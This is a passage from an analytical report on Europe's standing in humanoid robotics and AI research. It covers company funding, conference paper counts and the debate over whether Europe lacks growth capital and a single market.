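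American makers have done better in trials than in sales. In a ten-month pilot in 2025 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. That is a useful speed, about one part every 50 seconds, but BMW first had to install extra barriers and better 5G coverage. Agility Robotics listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion. It had reported $174,362 in revenue and no robot sales for the first half of the year, and its largest order, $300 million for 1,000 robots, comes from a related party. Tesla has started making its Optimus humanoid in California, and customers may receive the first ones in 2027, according to Owens's *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (2026).

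In 2025, a European company with no humanoid robot on the market was a few hundred machines behind the leading American companies and several thousand behind the leading Chinese ones.

### NEURA Robotics and the other European entrants

Xataka's *Creíamos que la carrera de los robots humanoides* lists seven European companies that make humanoids. They rely less on venture capital than American ones do and more on industrial groups, which act as investor, supplier and customer at once. Schaeffler has invested in NEURA Robotics, sells it components and buys its robots. The carmaker Renault has a similar arrangement with Wandercraft of France, and the shipbuilder Fincantieri has one with Generative Bionics of Italy. These arrangements give the robots factories to work in, but an order from an investor is weaker evidence of demand than one from an unconnected buyer, as with orders from Agility's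 related party.

NEURA, from Metzingen in south-west Germany, is the best-funded European robot maker. In June 2026, NEURA Robotics (2026) announced a round of up to $1.4 billion from investors including the cryptocurrency company Tether, Amazon, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Bosch, Schaeffler and the European Investment Bank. NEURA receives the full sum only if it meets performance targets that it has not published, according to StartupCafe's *1,4 miliarde dolari, finanțare pentru firma germană Neura Robotics* (2026). A person close to the deal put the company's value at about $7 billion. PitchBook had already recorded a €1.5 billion round for NEURA in March, with several of the same investors and a valuation of €5 billion. If this was the same deal, PitchBook's total for European venture capital in the first quarter includes money that NEURA may still have to earn.

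NEURA currently sells mostly collaborative arms, warehouse carts and washing robots. Its humanoid, the 4NE1, is a prototype that companies such as Bosch and Hyundai are testing, and customers will get the first ones no earlier than the end of 2026, according to CzechCrunch's *Z Evropy firmu na roboty a AI nepostavíš, smáli se mu*. The 4NE1 costs €98,000, while Unitree's much smaller G1 costs about €11,650.

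NEURA's targets are hard to reconcile with that timetable. It planned to build 6,000 humanoids in 2026, as Curry reported in *Germany’s Neura Robotics Hits $7B Valuation* (2026), and has promised to deliver 5 million by 2030. The company does not disclose how many it has built, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a Forbes report. Its order book is worth more than $1.1 billion, half of it for cobots. NEURA has paying customers, but so far its humanoid business consists of prototypes, reservations and forecasts.

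NEURA's origins are also partly Chinese. It began in 2019 as Han's Robot Germany, in effect a branch of the Chinese group Han's Laser. Its founder, David Reger, bought out the Chinese partners in 2020, after Midea's purchase of KUKA had made links to Chinese companies unpopular.

Agile Robots of Munich had installed over 20,000 robotic systems before it unveiled a humanoid in late 2025. It plans to make between 1,000 and 2,000 compact humanoids in 2027 with help from Nvidia, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Agile Robots prévoit jusqu'à 2 000 humanoïdes de recherche* (2026). It intends to sell them to universities and company laboratories, which also provide most of Unitree's humanoid revenue.

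Other entrants are closer to factory work, though on a small scale. Hexagon Robotics, the Swiss-based arm of a Swedish measurement-technology group, is piloting a wheeled humanoid at BMW's Leipzig plant and expects it to join production by the first quarter of 2027. The British company Humanoid aims to have robots working at Schaeffler by the end of 2026. Both dates come from the Indian Express article *In the AI ‘robogym,’ machines train to be more like humans*.

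The Swiss company Embodied AI unveiled a wheeled humanoid called AIR in November (Embodied AI, 2026). The company already has a two-armed machine in paid factory use, but AIR is still in tests with manufacturers. In 2027, the company plans to obtain the CE marking that machines need for sale in the EU. Bosch wants to start series production of humanoids in the Black Forest in August 2027, according to Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Ab August 2027*.

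### 1X and the move to California

1X, the company that might have given Europe a mass-produced humanoid, began in Norway but moved its headquarters to Palo Alto in the summer of 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotics startup plans to build 10,000 home robots in California* (2026). When it opened a factory in Hayward, California, in April 2026, 1X (2026) called itself "U.S.-based" and described the factory as proof that the future of humanoids was being built in America.

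1X's Hayward plant can make 10,000 NEO home robots a year, and the company wants to reach more than 100,000 by the end of 2027. 1X says it sold its first year's output within five days of opening orders in October 2025, but customers can order the $20,000 robot with a refundable deposit of only $200. The first robots off the line went to 1X's own laboratory and to internal testing in homes. As of October 2026, the company still planned to deliver to American customers later that year. Buyers elsewhere, including in Norway, will wait until at least 2027, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. The robot can do only basic chores on its own. For other chores, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee in the United States controls it through a virtual-reality headset.

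1X is now an American robot maker, but it still has links to Europe. The Swedish investment group EQT led its $100 million funding round in January 2024, the last that 1X had reported when the factory opened. EQT also plans to place 10,000 of the robots with companies it owns, so European firms may be among 1X's larger customers.

American trade rules may draw other European robot makers to the United States. Since July 2026, foreign humanoids and mobile robots have needed "conditional approval" from the Department of War to enter the American market, though fixed arms and models approved earlier are exempt. NEURA is preparing to manufacture in Detroit and aims to start in 2027.

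### Money, training data and the size of the market

Dealroom reported in June that investors had put $55.8 billion into robotics companies in the first months of 2026, almost double the previous record for a whole year. Most of it went to companies in the United States and China. NEURA's entire round, if it meets all its targets, would be 2.5% of the total. European investors have nonetheless become more interested. Robotics and drones rose from 17th in 2024 to 11th in 2025 among the 20 categories that PitchBook tracks in European venture capital.

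Money also buys training data, which is scarce for robots because they learn from movements that someone has to record or simulate, whereas language models can learn from existing text. More than 90 centres in China collect such data with humanoids, and at least 50 more are under development, according to the consultancy Interact Analysis. Europe has fewer than ten. NEURA has built one at Munich airport, where as many as 100 robots practise stacking boxes and sorting car parts around the clock, and it expected to have five worldwide by the end of 2026, including one in Hangzhou. Most of the big Chinese makers, however, depend on Nvidia's chips and simulation software. American companies ship few humanoids but supply much of the computing hardware and software that robots run on, a position no European company holds.

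European firms are thus underrepresented among humanoid makers but not in robotics as a whole. Humanoids are the newest part of the industry and, for now, a very small one. Even the highest estimate for 2025, 20,000 humanoids, is equal to about 3% of the 603,000 industrial robots that factories installed that year.

Smart Analytics Global expects half a million humanoid shipments a year by 2030, and Bank of America expects 1.2 million. The International Federation of Robotics expects factories to install 806,000 industrial robots in 2029. If Bank of America is right, annual shipments of humanoids, Europe's weakest field, will soon exceed annual installations of industrial robots, its strongest. Bank of America also forecast 90,000 humanoid shipments for 2026, and by Smart Analytics Global's count makers had shipped about a fifth of that by the end of June.

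## Who takes part in AI and robotics conferences

Universities as well as firms take part in AI conferences, so conference records cover European work that company figures miss. Conferences published only about 24% of AI papers in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, but researchers present much of the best-known machine learning work at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They also recruit there, find co-authors and hear what other laboratories are trying. Robotics researchers have their own conferences, including ICRA and the smaller CoRL, which focuses on robot learning.

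Accepted papers are the best guide to who does the research, because reviewers have judged them. Attendance is evidence of who meets whom, but it also depends on visas and travel budgets. Companies sponsor conferences mainly to recruit and become known, and they rent stands to show products. At ICRA 2026 in Vienna, the top sponsorship package cost €60,000 and a start-up's stand €2,000, according to ICRA's *Partnership & Exhibition Prospectus* (2025). Because neither costs much, a company missing from the sponsors' list probably chose not to sponsor.

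### Papers at the main AI conferences

Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* counts authorships, one for each author on each paper. China had 12,046, followed by the United States with 9,058, South Korea with 1,120, Britain with 1,044 and Germany with 924. Britain and Germany together had 1,968, so Europe had at least that many. The list covers only eight countries and ends with Australia at 455, so France, Switzerland and every other European country had at most 455 each.

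The United States and China do not always rank in the same order. At ICML 2025 the United States had 5,920 authorships and China had 5,521, followed by Britain (777) and Germany (564), according to Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*. Britain and Germany together had 23% as many authorships as the United States at ICML, about the same as at NeurIPS (22%).

No European organisation was among the eight largest contributors to either conference. At NeurIPS, seven of the eight were Chinese, led by Tsinghua University with 859 authorships, and the other was Google with 550. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) also analysed the NeurIPS papers by institution, for the mapping project AI World, and concluded that the hubs of Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco increasingly shape the field.

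The figures below for ICLR 2026 allow a comparison with Europe as one block. They come from SuanNi's *Tsinghua Tops ICLR 2026*, which summarises AI World's data. SuanNi calls them papers, but they are probably credits to institutions, so a paper from three institutions would count three times. An "oral" is a paper the organisers choose for a talk rather than only a poster.

| | Credits, ICLR 2026 | Share of credits | Orals | Orals as a share of credits |
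|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5,000 | 40% | 158 | 3.2% |
| United States | 3,785 | 30% | 222 | 5.9% |
| Europe | 1,594 | 13% | 85 | 5.3% |
| Elsewhere | 2,192 | 17% | 84 | 3.8% |

ICLR's organisers chose European papers for talks at a slightly lower rate than American papers and a much higher rate than Chinese ones. One of the three papers that won or nearly won the main award was also European, from Kaiserslautern, Zurich and the Max Planck Institute. By the organisers' judgement, Europe lags much more in the quantity of its research than in its quality.

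If Europe's ratio to the United States were the same at NeurIPS as at ICLR, Europe would have had about 3,800 authorships at NeurIPS in 2025. This estimate is rough because the two counts use different units, but it would put Europe well ahead of South Korea and at about a third of China's total.

AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) gives a gloomier comparison, with Singapore and South Korea competitive with the whole EU27. It covers only the hundred institutions with the most papers, which can understate the output of regions where research is spread over many medium-sized universities. It also leaves out Britain and Switzerland, the strongest European contributors. In the NeurIPS count, which has no such cut-off, Germany alone was ahead of Singapore.

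Europe does even better on broader measures. According to Stanford HAI, it produced 11% of the world's AI publications in 2024 and the United States 7%, though the country was unknown for 39%. Europe also received 19.5% of citations, against 12.6% for the United States. The ten European countries that Stanford HAI lists had about 165,000 AI authors and inventors in 2025, three-quarters of the American number. Europe falls further behind the United States on measures closer to the frontier. Its ICLR credits were 42% of the American total, and the ratio for notable models was 2 to 50.

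### Universities, European companies and American laboratories

Paper Copilot does not sort authorships by type of employer, and SuanNi does so only for China, where companies accounted for a quarter of authorships. The closest figures for Europe, from Stanford HAI, cover all AI publications, not just those at the leading conferences. In 2024 universities produced 55% of AI publications in Europe, about the same share as in China, and 51% in the United States. Industry produced at most 17% in Europe and nearly a quarter in the United States.

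That 17% probably includes the European offices of American companies, because Stanford HAI assigns publications, like models, by the author's institution. Papers from Google's laboratories in London and Zurich would therefore count toward Europe's industrial share. European companies' own share is probably below 17%, but the data don't separate the two groups.

Most European papers at NeurIPS probably come from universities and public research institutes. Even if half of Google's 550 authorships came from its European offices, they would make up only about 7% of the estimated European total. Other American companies would add to that share, but each had fewer authorships than Google.

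Where AI specialists work may help explain why European companies publish so little. Dealroom and Prosus, an Amsterdam technology investor, estimated that 53% of Europe's AI specialists work in traditional industries such as consulting, banking and manufacturing, against 40% in the United States, according to The Decoder's *Europe's AI paradox is record adoption that funds foreign ecosystems*. Digital technology companies employ 33% of the specialists in Europe and 46% in the United States. Europe and the United States have about equal numbers of specialists, so Europe has some 40,000 fewer in technology companies.

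The remaining 14%, which presumably includes universities, is the same on both sides, so the difference is mainly between kinds of company. A specialist who builds fraud detection for a bank may be as able as one at Google, but has less reason to submit papers to NeurIPS, and the bank may not want its methods published. The figures depend on how Dealroom and Prosus define an AI specialist.

### Robotics conferences

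Europe's weakness in learning-based robotics is similar to its weakness in AI. Paper Copilot's *CORL 2025 Venue Overview* lists 916 authorships for the United States, 334 for China, 83 for Germany, 54 for Britain and 41 for Switzerland. The three European countries' combined total of 178 is about a fifth of the American figure, and no other European country had more than 27. The Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) accepted only 263 papers, so a few productive groups can change a country's position. Marco Hutter of ETH Zurich, for example, was among the five authors with the most papers.

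American companies also supply the software for some European robots. Google DeepMind was a top-level sponsor of CoRL 2025 and presented its models there. Franka, a German maker of robot arms, had tested one of these models and used a small amount of extra training data to teach its two-armed robot to fold clothes.

ICRA is much larger and covers every kind of robot. Its 2026 meeting received 4,947 papers from 86 countries and accepted 1,882, according to the website *Paper Explorer*. According to the organisers, 4,227 of the 6,938 participants in Atlanta in 2025 came from North America (61%), 1,649 from Asia and Australia (24%) and 982 from Europe (14%). ICRA's *Partners* ranks Germany fourth by attendance, with Britain, Italy and Switzerland also in the top ten.

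Asia was "particularly strongly represented" among both exhibitors and participants at the 2026 ICRA robotics conference, according to Vienna Convention Bureau's *IEEE ICRA 2026*, although holding it in Vienna should have favoured European companies by making it cheaper for them to attend. *ICRA 2026* (2026), by the conference organiser AIM Group, reports 196 exhibitors, compared with 120 to 130 in earlier years.

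ICRA's *Confirmed Partners and Exhibitors* lists about 140 names. By headquarters, roughly 60 are Chinese companies, 30 are European and a dozen are American. The rest are mostly universities, public bodies, publishers and companies from other countries. A few names are too obscure to place, so the numbers could be off by several either way. The list is also incomplete, as the final number of exhibitors was 196.

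Most of the European companies make arms, hands, motors or sensors. They include KUKA, Franka, the Swiss motor maker maxon and Britain's Shadow Robot Company. Many of the humanoid makers are Chinese, including Unitree, AgiBot and Booster Robotics. humanoid.guide's *ICRA 2026 Vienna*, a trade report from the exhibition floor, named three humanoid makers as its favourites, all of them Chinese. Robot sales follow the same pattern.

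Counting stands can understate European participation. The industry association euRobotics (2025) offered its members places on a shared stand in Vienna, with one entry in the exhibitors' list under the association's name, so several small European companies may appear as one. The count can also overstate European participation, because Chinese-owned KUKA is counted as European here.

Location probably affects attendance at trade fairs even more than at research conferences. Companies go to CES in Las Vegas or the World Robot Conference in Beijing largely to find customers, so local firms have more reason to attend. A low European share at either would be weak evidence that Europe has a low share of the industry.

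### Host cities, visas and counting methods

Only two of the 14 in-person NeurIPS meetings from 2010 to 2025 were in Europe (Granada in 2011 and Barcelona in 2016), and the other twelve were in North America, according to the organisers' fact sheet, NeurIPS (2025). To attend, European researchers therefore usually had to pay for a transatlantic flight and often needed permission to enter the host country.

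NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City in 2025, partly because some people had trouble getting visas, according to the event listing webMOBI (2025). Only 463 people registered there, compared with about 24,500 in San Diego. Europeans could also attend EurIPS in Copenhagen, where authors could present papers that NeurIPS had accepted, according to the European research network ELLIS (2025).

NeurIPS has three official sites in 2026, Paris, Sydney and Atlanta, and runs from 6 to 13 December. It accepted 28 workshops for Paris and 26 for Atlanta (NeurIPS, 2026). The acceptance rates imply about 110 proposals for each city, so demand for a European site was about as great as for an American one.

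A conference's location distorts paper counts less than attendance figures, because authors who stay at home are still counted. CoRL 2025 took place in Seoul, yet authors in South Korea had only 35 authorships, fewer than those in Switzerland. Attendance is also much more selective. For 2026, NeurIPS (2026) guarantees one place per accepted paper, for the presenting author, and co-authors must compete with the general public for the remaining places. ICRA went further and refused online presentations, so a team that could not send anyone lost its slot, which is harder on poorer universities than on large companies.

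Location also has some effect on papers, because submission rules can follow the host's law. The foundation behind NeurIPS is based in California. In March 2026, its handbook linked to a broad American list of sanctioned organisations, which appeared to exclude Chinese companies such as Megvii and their collaborators. The organisers withdrew the rule after four days and apologised, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

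China's association for science and technology nevertheless stopped paying for researchers to attend NeurIPS 2026 and stopped counting the conference's papers in its evaluations, the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times reported in *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. If Chinese researchers submitted fewer papers as a result, Europe's percentage will rise in 2026 even if Europeans wrote no more papers.

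The results also depend on how papers are counted. Paper Copilot counts authorships, so a paper by nine people in Shanghai and one in Munich gives China nine and Germany one, while a count by country would give each of them one. Large Chinese teams would therefore make Europe look smaller in Paper Copilot's data. Many researchers work for both a university and a company, and AI World credits both.

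AI World has also changed where it gets authors' affiliations. For NeurIPS 2025 it used their profiles on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions, while for ICLR 2026 it used the papers themselves. The papers are more reliable, since a profile may be out of date. But a difference between the two conferences might come from the change in method alone, so these figures cannot establish whether Europe's share is rising or falling.

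### Research papers and safety norms

The organisations with the most papers are often not the ones with the most control over frontier models. OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, more than any other developer, but it is not among the eight largest contributors to NeurIPS or ICML. According to Stanford HAI, developers withheld the training code of 80 of the year's 95 notable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing basic facts, such as size, about several of their most powerful models. Much of what these companies learn about their models' dangers probably never reaches a conference.

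Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025), in *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025*, found that Europe specialises in explainable AI, which bears on safety because it aims to make clear why a model gave a particular answer. They describe European laboratories as global leaders in the subject "in relative terms", meaning that it takes up an unusually large part of Europe's research. Even if Europe's share of papers on the subject were double its 13% share at ICLR, about three-quarters would still come from elsewhere.

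Those papers can still affect safety norms if developers use the methods to test their models, or if regulators and standards committees write the methods into requirements. Explaining a decision matters most in high-risk uses such as hiring, where a rejected applicant may want reasons, and less in testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. Writing a paper does not give a researcher a vote on a company's safety framework or a technical standard.

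## The view that Europe lacks growth capital and a single market

Europe has about as many AI specialists as the United States, and conference organisers pick its papers for talks almost as often as American ones. Many European officials and investors therefore think the problem starts later, when a researcher has founded a company and needs money and customers to expand. They argue that Europe is short of growth capital, the large, late rounds of venture capital that pay for expansion after a product exists. They also say that a company selling across the EU has to deal with 27 national legal systems.

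Two former Italian prime ministers set out the case in 2024. Letta's *Much more than a Market* (2024), a report to EU leaders, covers the single market, the rules that let goods, services, capital and people cross the EU's internal borders. Draghi's *The future of European competitiveness* (2024) covers the EU economy as a whole. Letta thinks the money exists but goes to the wrong places, writing in *Unlocking Europe's strategic future* that "Europe is not short of capital. It is short of capital mobilisation." Draghi gives more weight to barriers within the single market. In his account, companies that cannot easily expand across the EU have weaker prospects and so need less finance, and many of the best look to the United States for both investors and customers.

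### Funding at each stage

Europe and the United States each produce about 900 new venture-backed AI companies a year, according to Dealroom. *European AI Competitiveness Beyond Frontier Models*, by the think tank interface, uses Dealroom's data and finds that 51% of AI start-ups selling general business software are American and the rest are from the EU, Britain and Switzerland. The data probably miss some American start-ups, so Europe may be a little further behind.

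Early investment is also fairly close. The gap opens as companies grow, as Dealroom's figures for AI venture capital in 2025 show.

| Stage | Europe | United States | American total as a multiple of the European |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | $3.6 billion | $4.9 billion | 1.4 |
| Breakout (first large expansion) | $6.6 billion | $18.1 billion | 2.7 |
| Late | $11.6 billion | $141 billion | 12.2 |

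Dealroom's summary puts American late-stage funding at nine times Europe's, but its figures work out at twelve times. A few very large deals account for much of the gap, but removing the world's five largest AI deals of the year would still leave the American total at almost seven times Europe's, even if all five were American late-stage rounds.

European investors play a smaller part in larger funding rounds. According to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025), EU investors provide most of the money in rounds below €10 million for the EU's AI start-ups, but once an AI round exceeds €25 million, EU participation is only 26%. American and British investors provide the bulk of the capital at that stage. The 26% would be higher if Britain counted as European, but Dealroom, which does count it, still finds that foreign investors, mainly American, supply over half of late-stage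 money.

Finally, the company moves abroad or sells itself. According to Draghi, Europe produced 147 "unicorns", start-ups valued above $1 billion, between 2008 and 2021, and 40 of them later moved their headquarters abroad, nearly all to the United States. The Systemic Risk Centre's *Europe's savings glut won't finance its future* (2026) describes how other companies sell early to a larger company or list their shares on a foreign exchange because they lack late-stage funding.

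The humanoid maker 1X does not fit this account very well, because it moved to California the year after EQT, a European investor, led its funding round. Its first customers are American, which fits Draghi's emphasis on the market better than Letta's on capital.

### Why European funds are small

A venture fund spreads its money over many companies because most of them fail, so the size of the fund limits the size of any one investment. A €300 million fund that put €100 million into one company would be staking a third of its money on it. Leading a very large round takes a fund of several billion euros, and that money usually comes from institutions that can wait ten years for a return, such as pension funds, insurers and university endowments.

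European institutions put less into such funds. American pension funds tend to hold more than 10% of their portfolios in private equity, venture capital and infrastructure, while EU pension funds held 4.3% in 2022, according to the Milken Institute's *Investing in Europe's Competitiveness* (2025). EU pension funds also have less money to invest, because in much of the EU the state pays pensions mainly out of current workers' contributions. The Netherlands, Switzerland and the Nordic countries do have large funds, and Dealroom thinks these could put much more into venture capital.

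Dealroom estimates that raising the share of European pension money in venture and growth funds from 0.12% to 3% would bring in €100 billion. That is right if the pension funds hold about €3.5 trillion, but Dealroom also gives their assets as €13 trillion, which would make the sum about €375 billion. Even €100 billion is more than all the venture capital that PitchBook counted in Europe in 2025, so pension funds that tried to invest it quickly would have trouble finding enough good companies.

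Households also hold €33.5 trillion in savings, more than twice the EU's annual output, but much of it sits in banks because people prefer cash to market investments, according to Bruegel's *EU savers need a single-market place to invest* (2024). Banks are poorly suited to financing AI companies because they want collateral they can sell if the borrower fails, and a young AI company has mostly staff and software. Selling shares suits such a company better because investors accept the risk of losing everything in return for part of the gains.

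Venture funds also need to get their money back, which they do when a company lists on a stock market or a bigger company buys it. Europe has few large listings, so funds often sell on a foreign exchange or to a foreign buyer. Draghi therefore wants to make European stock markets more attractive. He also wants a review of the capital rules that discourage insurers from holding shares in young companies.

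Letta proposes a "savings and investments union" that would make it easier for Europeans to invest across borders. About €300 billion of European savings goes to foreign markets each year, mainly American ones. Adding a tenth of that to the AI venture capital that EU and British firms received in 2025 would more than double it. The Atlantic Council's *The Enrico Letta Report and the state of the EU's Capital Market* objects that Letta does not address the root causes of the outflow of savings. The Centre for European Reform, a London think tank, considers the capital-markets proposals his most important contribution, but its *Enrico Letta's report* (2024) criticises him for avoiding the trade-offs.

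### Twenty-seven legal systems

A French start-up that wants to hire in Germany and sell in Poland has to learn three sets of rules on tax, employment and insolvency. Bernasconi, Cordemans and colleagues (2025) report in *What is the untapped potential of the EU Single Market?*, an article for the European Central Bank, that the EU has 27 different systems of value-added tax and that only about 5% of public contracts go to firms from another country. The low share of cross-border contracts matters for AI companies that want to sell to hospitals or ministries. Poitiers, Tagliapietra and colleagues (2024) report that trade in goods between regions of one member state is four times as large as trade between regions in different EU countries.

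The most quoted measure of these barriers comes from economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). *Europe's Productivity Weakness* (Adilbish, Cerdeiro and colleagues, 2025) estimates that trade costs between EU countries in 2020 were equivalent to a tariff of 44% on goods and 110% on services. The equivalent between American states is 15% for manufactured goods, according to an IMF text quoted in Conversable Economist's *Europe's Internal Trade Barriers* (2025).

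The economists inferred these hypothetical tariffs from a gravity model, which predicts trade between two places from the size of their economies and the distance between them. They compared how much EU countries sold to one another with how much they sold at home, adjusting for distance, shared borders, shared languages and the origins of each legal system. They attributed the remaining shortfall in cross-border trade to barriers. Then they calculated the tariff that would have reduced trade by the same amount, using estimates of how strongly buyers in each industry respond to price.

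The remainder is the weak point because it includes everything the model leaves out. If Italians prefer Italian food, the model counts that preference as a barrier. Adilbish and colleagues acknowledge this and call their figures upper bounds. They also found that the 44% estimate falls to 30% when they use one price response for all goods instead of one per industry. An earlier study by the economists Keith Head and Thierry Mayer, using different trade data, estimated 8%. European Central Bank economists estimated 67% for goods and 95% for services, according to Bloomberg's *Europe's Own Trade Barriers Are Worse Than Trump's, ECB Finds* (2026).

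Politicians usually leave the caveat out. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen used the IMF's figures in her 2025 State of the Union speech, and glozematrix called this misleading at best in *Claims about the EU's internal trade barriers are overblown*. Bini Smaghi (2025) argued in *Europe's Internal Tariffs* that the 44% figure lacks solid analytical foundations. Bernasconi and colleagues addressed a more useful question, how far governments could reduce the barriers, by comparing the EU with one well-integrated member. If every country traded as openly as the Netherlands, barriers would fall by about 8 percentage points for goods and 9 for services, which is worthwhile but far less than removing a 110% tariff.

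It is also unclear how much these averages apply to AI. Services include healthcare and property, which are rarely sold across borders, while a customer in Lisbon can use a model from Paris as easily as one from Porto. Dealroom finds about twice as many users of language models in Europe as in the United States, and most of the Europeans use American products. OpenAI and Google have therefore built large European businesses across the same 27 legal systems. Draghi would answer that young companies, unlike large ones, cannot afford the lawyers this requires. The single-market argument therefore applies better to start-ups that sell specialised software to banks or hospitals, country by country, than to developers of general-purpose models, whose costs are mostly chips.

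### Whether money follows returns

One objection is that capital goes where investors expect to earn the most, so Europe has little growth capital because it has few companies worth investing in. Savers who prefer American shares may have judged well. Draghi accepts much of this argument, writing that low venture finance in Europe reflects "lower levels of demand", which he blames on the fragmented market.

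Dealroom's data on success rates seem to support the objection. Of the start-ups that raised a seed round between 2015 and 2020, 4.5% in the United States and 1.4% in Europe later reached a value of $1 billion or revenue of $100 million. An investor comparing those rates would choose the United States. But a shortage of late-stage money would itself stall companies, so Europe's low rate could be a result of the shortage as well as a reason for it.

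A company that can raise money freely should not change its investment plans because of one unexpectedly good or bad year, since it can borrow or sell shares to cover a shortfall. In the IMF paper, Adilbish and colleagues found that an unexpected 1% rise in sales increased investment by 0.4% at listed European technology firms and by only 0.1% at American ones. Young, fast-growing European firms also earned more from each extra unit of capital than large firms did, and the difference tended to persist, which suggests that investors were leaving profitable opportunities unfunded.

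This is decent evidence that some European companies are short of money, but it does not come from AI developers. The listed firms are well past the start-up stage, and the economists had no comparable American data for the young firms. High returns on extra capital can also reflect high risk.

There is another reason to think that a general shortage of capital explains only part of the gap. Between 2020 and 2025, American venture capital totalled €1.33 trillion and European venture capital €252 billion, a ratio of about five to one, according to the European Commission. Investors put 34% of the American money into AI and 18% of the European, so the ratio for AI was about ten to one. If the total amount of venture capital had been the only difference, the ratio for AI would also have been about five to one. A few very large American rounds account for some of the difference, but European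 investors also seem to have chosen other sectors.

Draghi notes that high-growth European companies can usually raise capital from international investors, as Mistral did in its latest round, which Samsung helped to lead. A shortage of European capital therefore probably affects who owns Europe's best AI companies more than whether they get funded. This is a weaker claim than advocates of the view make, but ownership still matters for influence over safety norms.

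Several advocates of this view would gain from the remedy. Atomico and Prosus invest in start-ups, and Prosus's head of strategy co-wrote Dealroom's report. EQT won the contract to manage the EU's new fund. Draghi and the IMF's economists manage no venture funds, and Draghi gives a larger role to the divided market than to the lack of capital.

### South Korea and China

South Korea is hard to reconcile with either part of this view. Stanford HAI credits it with five notable models in 2025, compared with two for all of Europe. Its AI firms cannot have received more venture capital than Europe's, because OECD figures show that all countries outside the US, EU, Britain and China received about $21 billion combined, less than the EU27 and Britain together. That group also includes Israel, Canada, India and Japan. South Korea doesn't have a large home market either, since its population of about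 52 million is smaller than Italy's.

South Korea has industrial groups such as Samsung and LG, which can pay for AI research out of the profits from phones, chips and appliances. Five models is a small number, and a country can get on to Epoch AI's hand-picked list without reaching the frontier. Still, South Korea produced more than twice as many notable models as Europe with a smaller market and less venture capital, so neither a large home market nor plentiful venture capital can be a requirement for building them.

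China provides similar evidence on a larger scale. Technology groups such as Alibaba, which can fund training from their other businesses, released about half of its notable models. The start-ups that relied on outside investors are a closer comparison for Europe. Three of them, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, had four times as many notable models as all of Europe in 2025, although China's AI firms together raised less than half as much venture capital as those of the EU27 and Britain. Even allowing for government support and lower costs in China, a shortage of venture capital alone does not easily explain why Europe had only two.

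How investors divide the money may explain more. Over 75% of Europe's AI venture funding goes to specialised applications in fields such as health, energy and defence, according to Dealroom, which leaves under $5.5 billion of Europe's 2025 total for everything else, including models and data centres. European industrial companies are also cautious about AI. They supply 25% of the venture capital invested in the EU but only 15% of the share that goes to AI, the European Commission reports.

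A supporter of the capital view could fairly reply that Europe lacks companies able to fund training from profits, as Alibaba does in China, so venture capital has to fund it instead. But that explains the gap by which industries Europe has rather than by its savings and pension rules, and pension reform would not create such companies.

### What the 2026 funding should produce

European funding for AI and computing start-ups roughly doubled in 2026. If a lack of money was holding European companies back, the increase should lead to more and better models after a delay. A company has to buy chips, hire people and run experiments before it can train anything large, so the money Mistral raised in September 2026 will hardly affect that year's count of notable models. The 2027 count, which Stanford HAI would normally publish in spring 2028, will be a better test.

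Two other signs would appear sooner, with EU investors' participation in AI deals above €25 million rising from 26% and fewer successful companies moving their headquarters to America. If European companies raise far more and still move, as 1X did, the cause is more likely to be the market or something else about Europe than a lack of capital.

Supporters of this view can explain away a disappointing result by pointing out that American companies in the same fields still raised many times as much as European ones in 2026. If reaching the frontier depends on matching the leaders' spending, the doubling of European funding was too small to make a difference, and no realistic increase would be enough. A fairer test compares European firms with developers that have similar budgets. If Mistral cannot overtake Chinese start-ups that have raised no more money than it has, capital is not its main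 problem.

The pattern of the 2026 rise already fits the objection about returns better than the theory of a late-stage shortage. Two of the largest investments went to AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, which had only just started. Investors apparently will invest very large sums in Europe when they believe in the founders.

### Progress on the remedies

The EU's main answer to the shortage of growth capital is the Scaleup Europe Fund, which von der Leyen announced in 2025 and the Commission legally set up in the summer of 2026 with a target of €5 billion. Advocates want to draw pension funds and insurers into venture capital, and the fund's founding investors include the Dutch pension fund ABP and the German insurer Allianz, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches €5b tech fund to compete globally on critical innovations*. The fund backs technology companies from their second main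 funding round (Series B) onwards, and its manager is investing a significant amount of its own money, according to EQT (2026).

The fund first invested in the Finnish satellite company Iceye, as Staunstrup (2026) reported in *EQT:s nya jättefond gör debut, satsar på finskt spionsatellitbolag*. Iceye's valuation had risen from €2.4 billion to more than €10 billion in half a year, so it could probably have found the money elsewhere. The fund then helped lead Mistral's September round. Even if the fund reaches €5 billion and spends all of it on AI in a single year, it would close less than 5% of the 2025 gap between American and European late-stage AI funding.

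In March 2026, the Commission proposed "EU Inc", an optional company form with one set of rules across the EU, to make the single market less divided. Draghi had recommended something similar. A founder could register online within two days for at most €100, according to The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to unified corporate rules, but anti-crime safeguards remain key*. National law would still govern taxes, social security and most employment rules, so EU Inc would remove only some of the barriers a growing company faces.

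The member states agreed their position on 23 October, according to the Council of the EU's *EU Inc* (2026). They dropped the planned central register, according to *EU Inc* (2026), a summary by the law firm Matheson. They also limited the scheme's common stock-option plan, which helps young companies pay staff in shares, to firms with up to 750 employees and €150 million in annual turnover. Mistral, Europe's leading model developer, expects revenue well above that limit, so it would be too big to use the plan.

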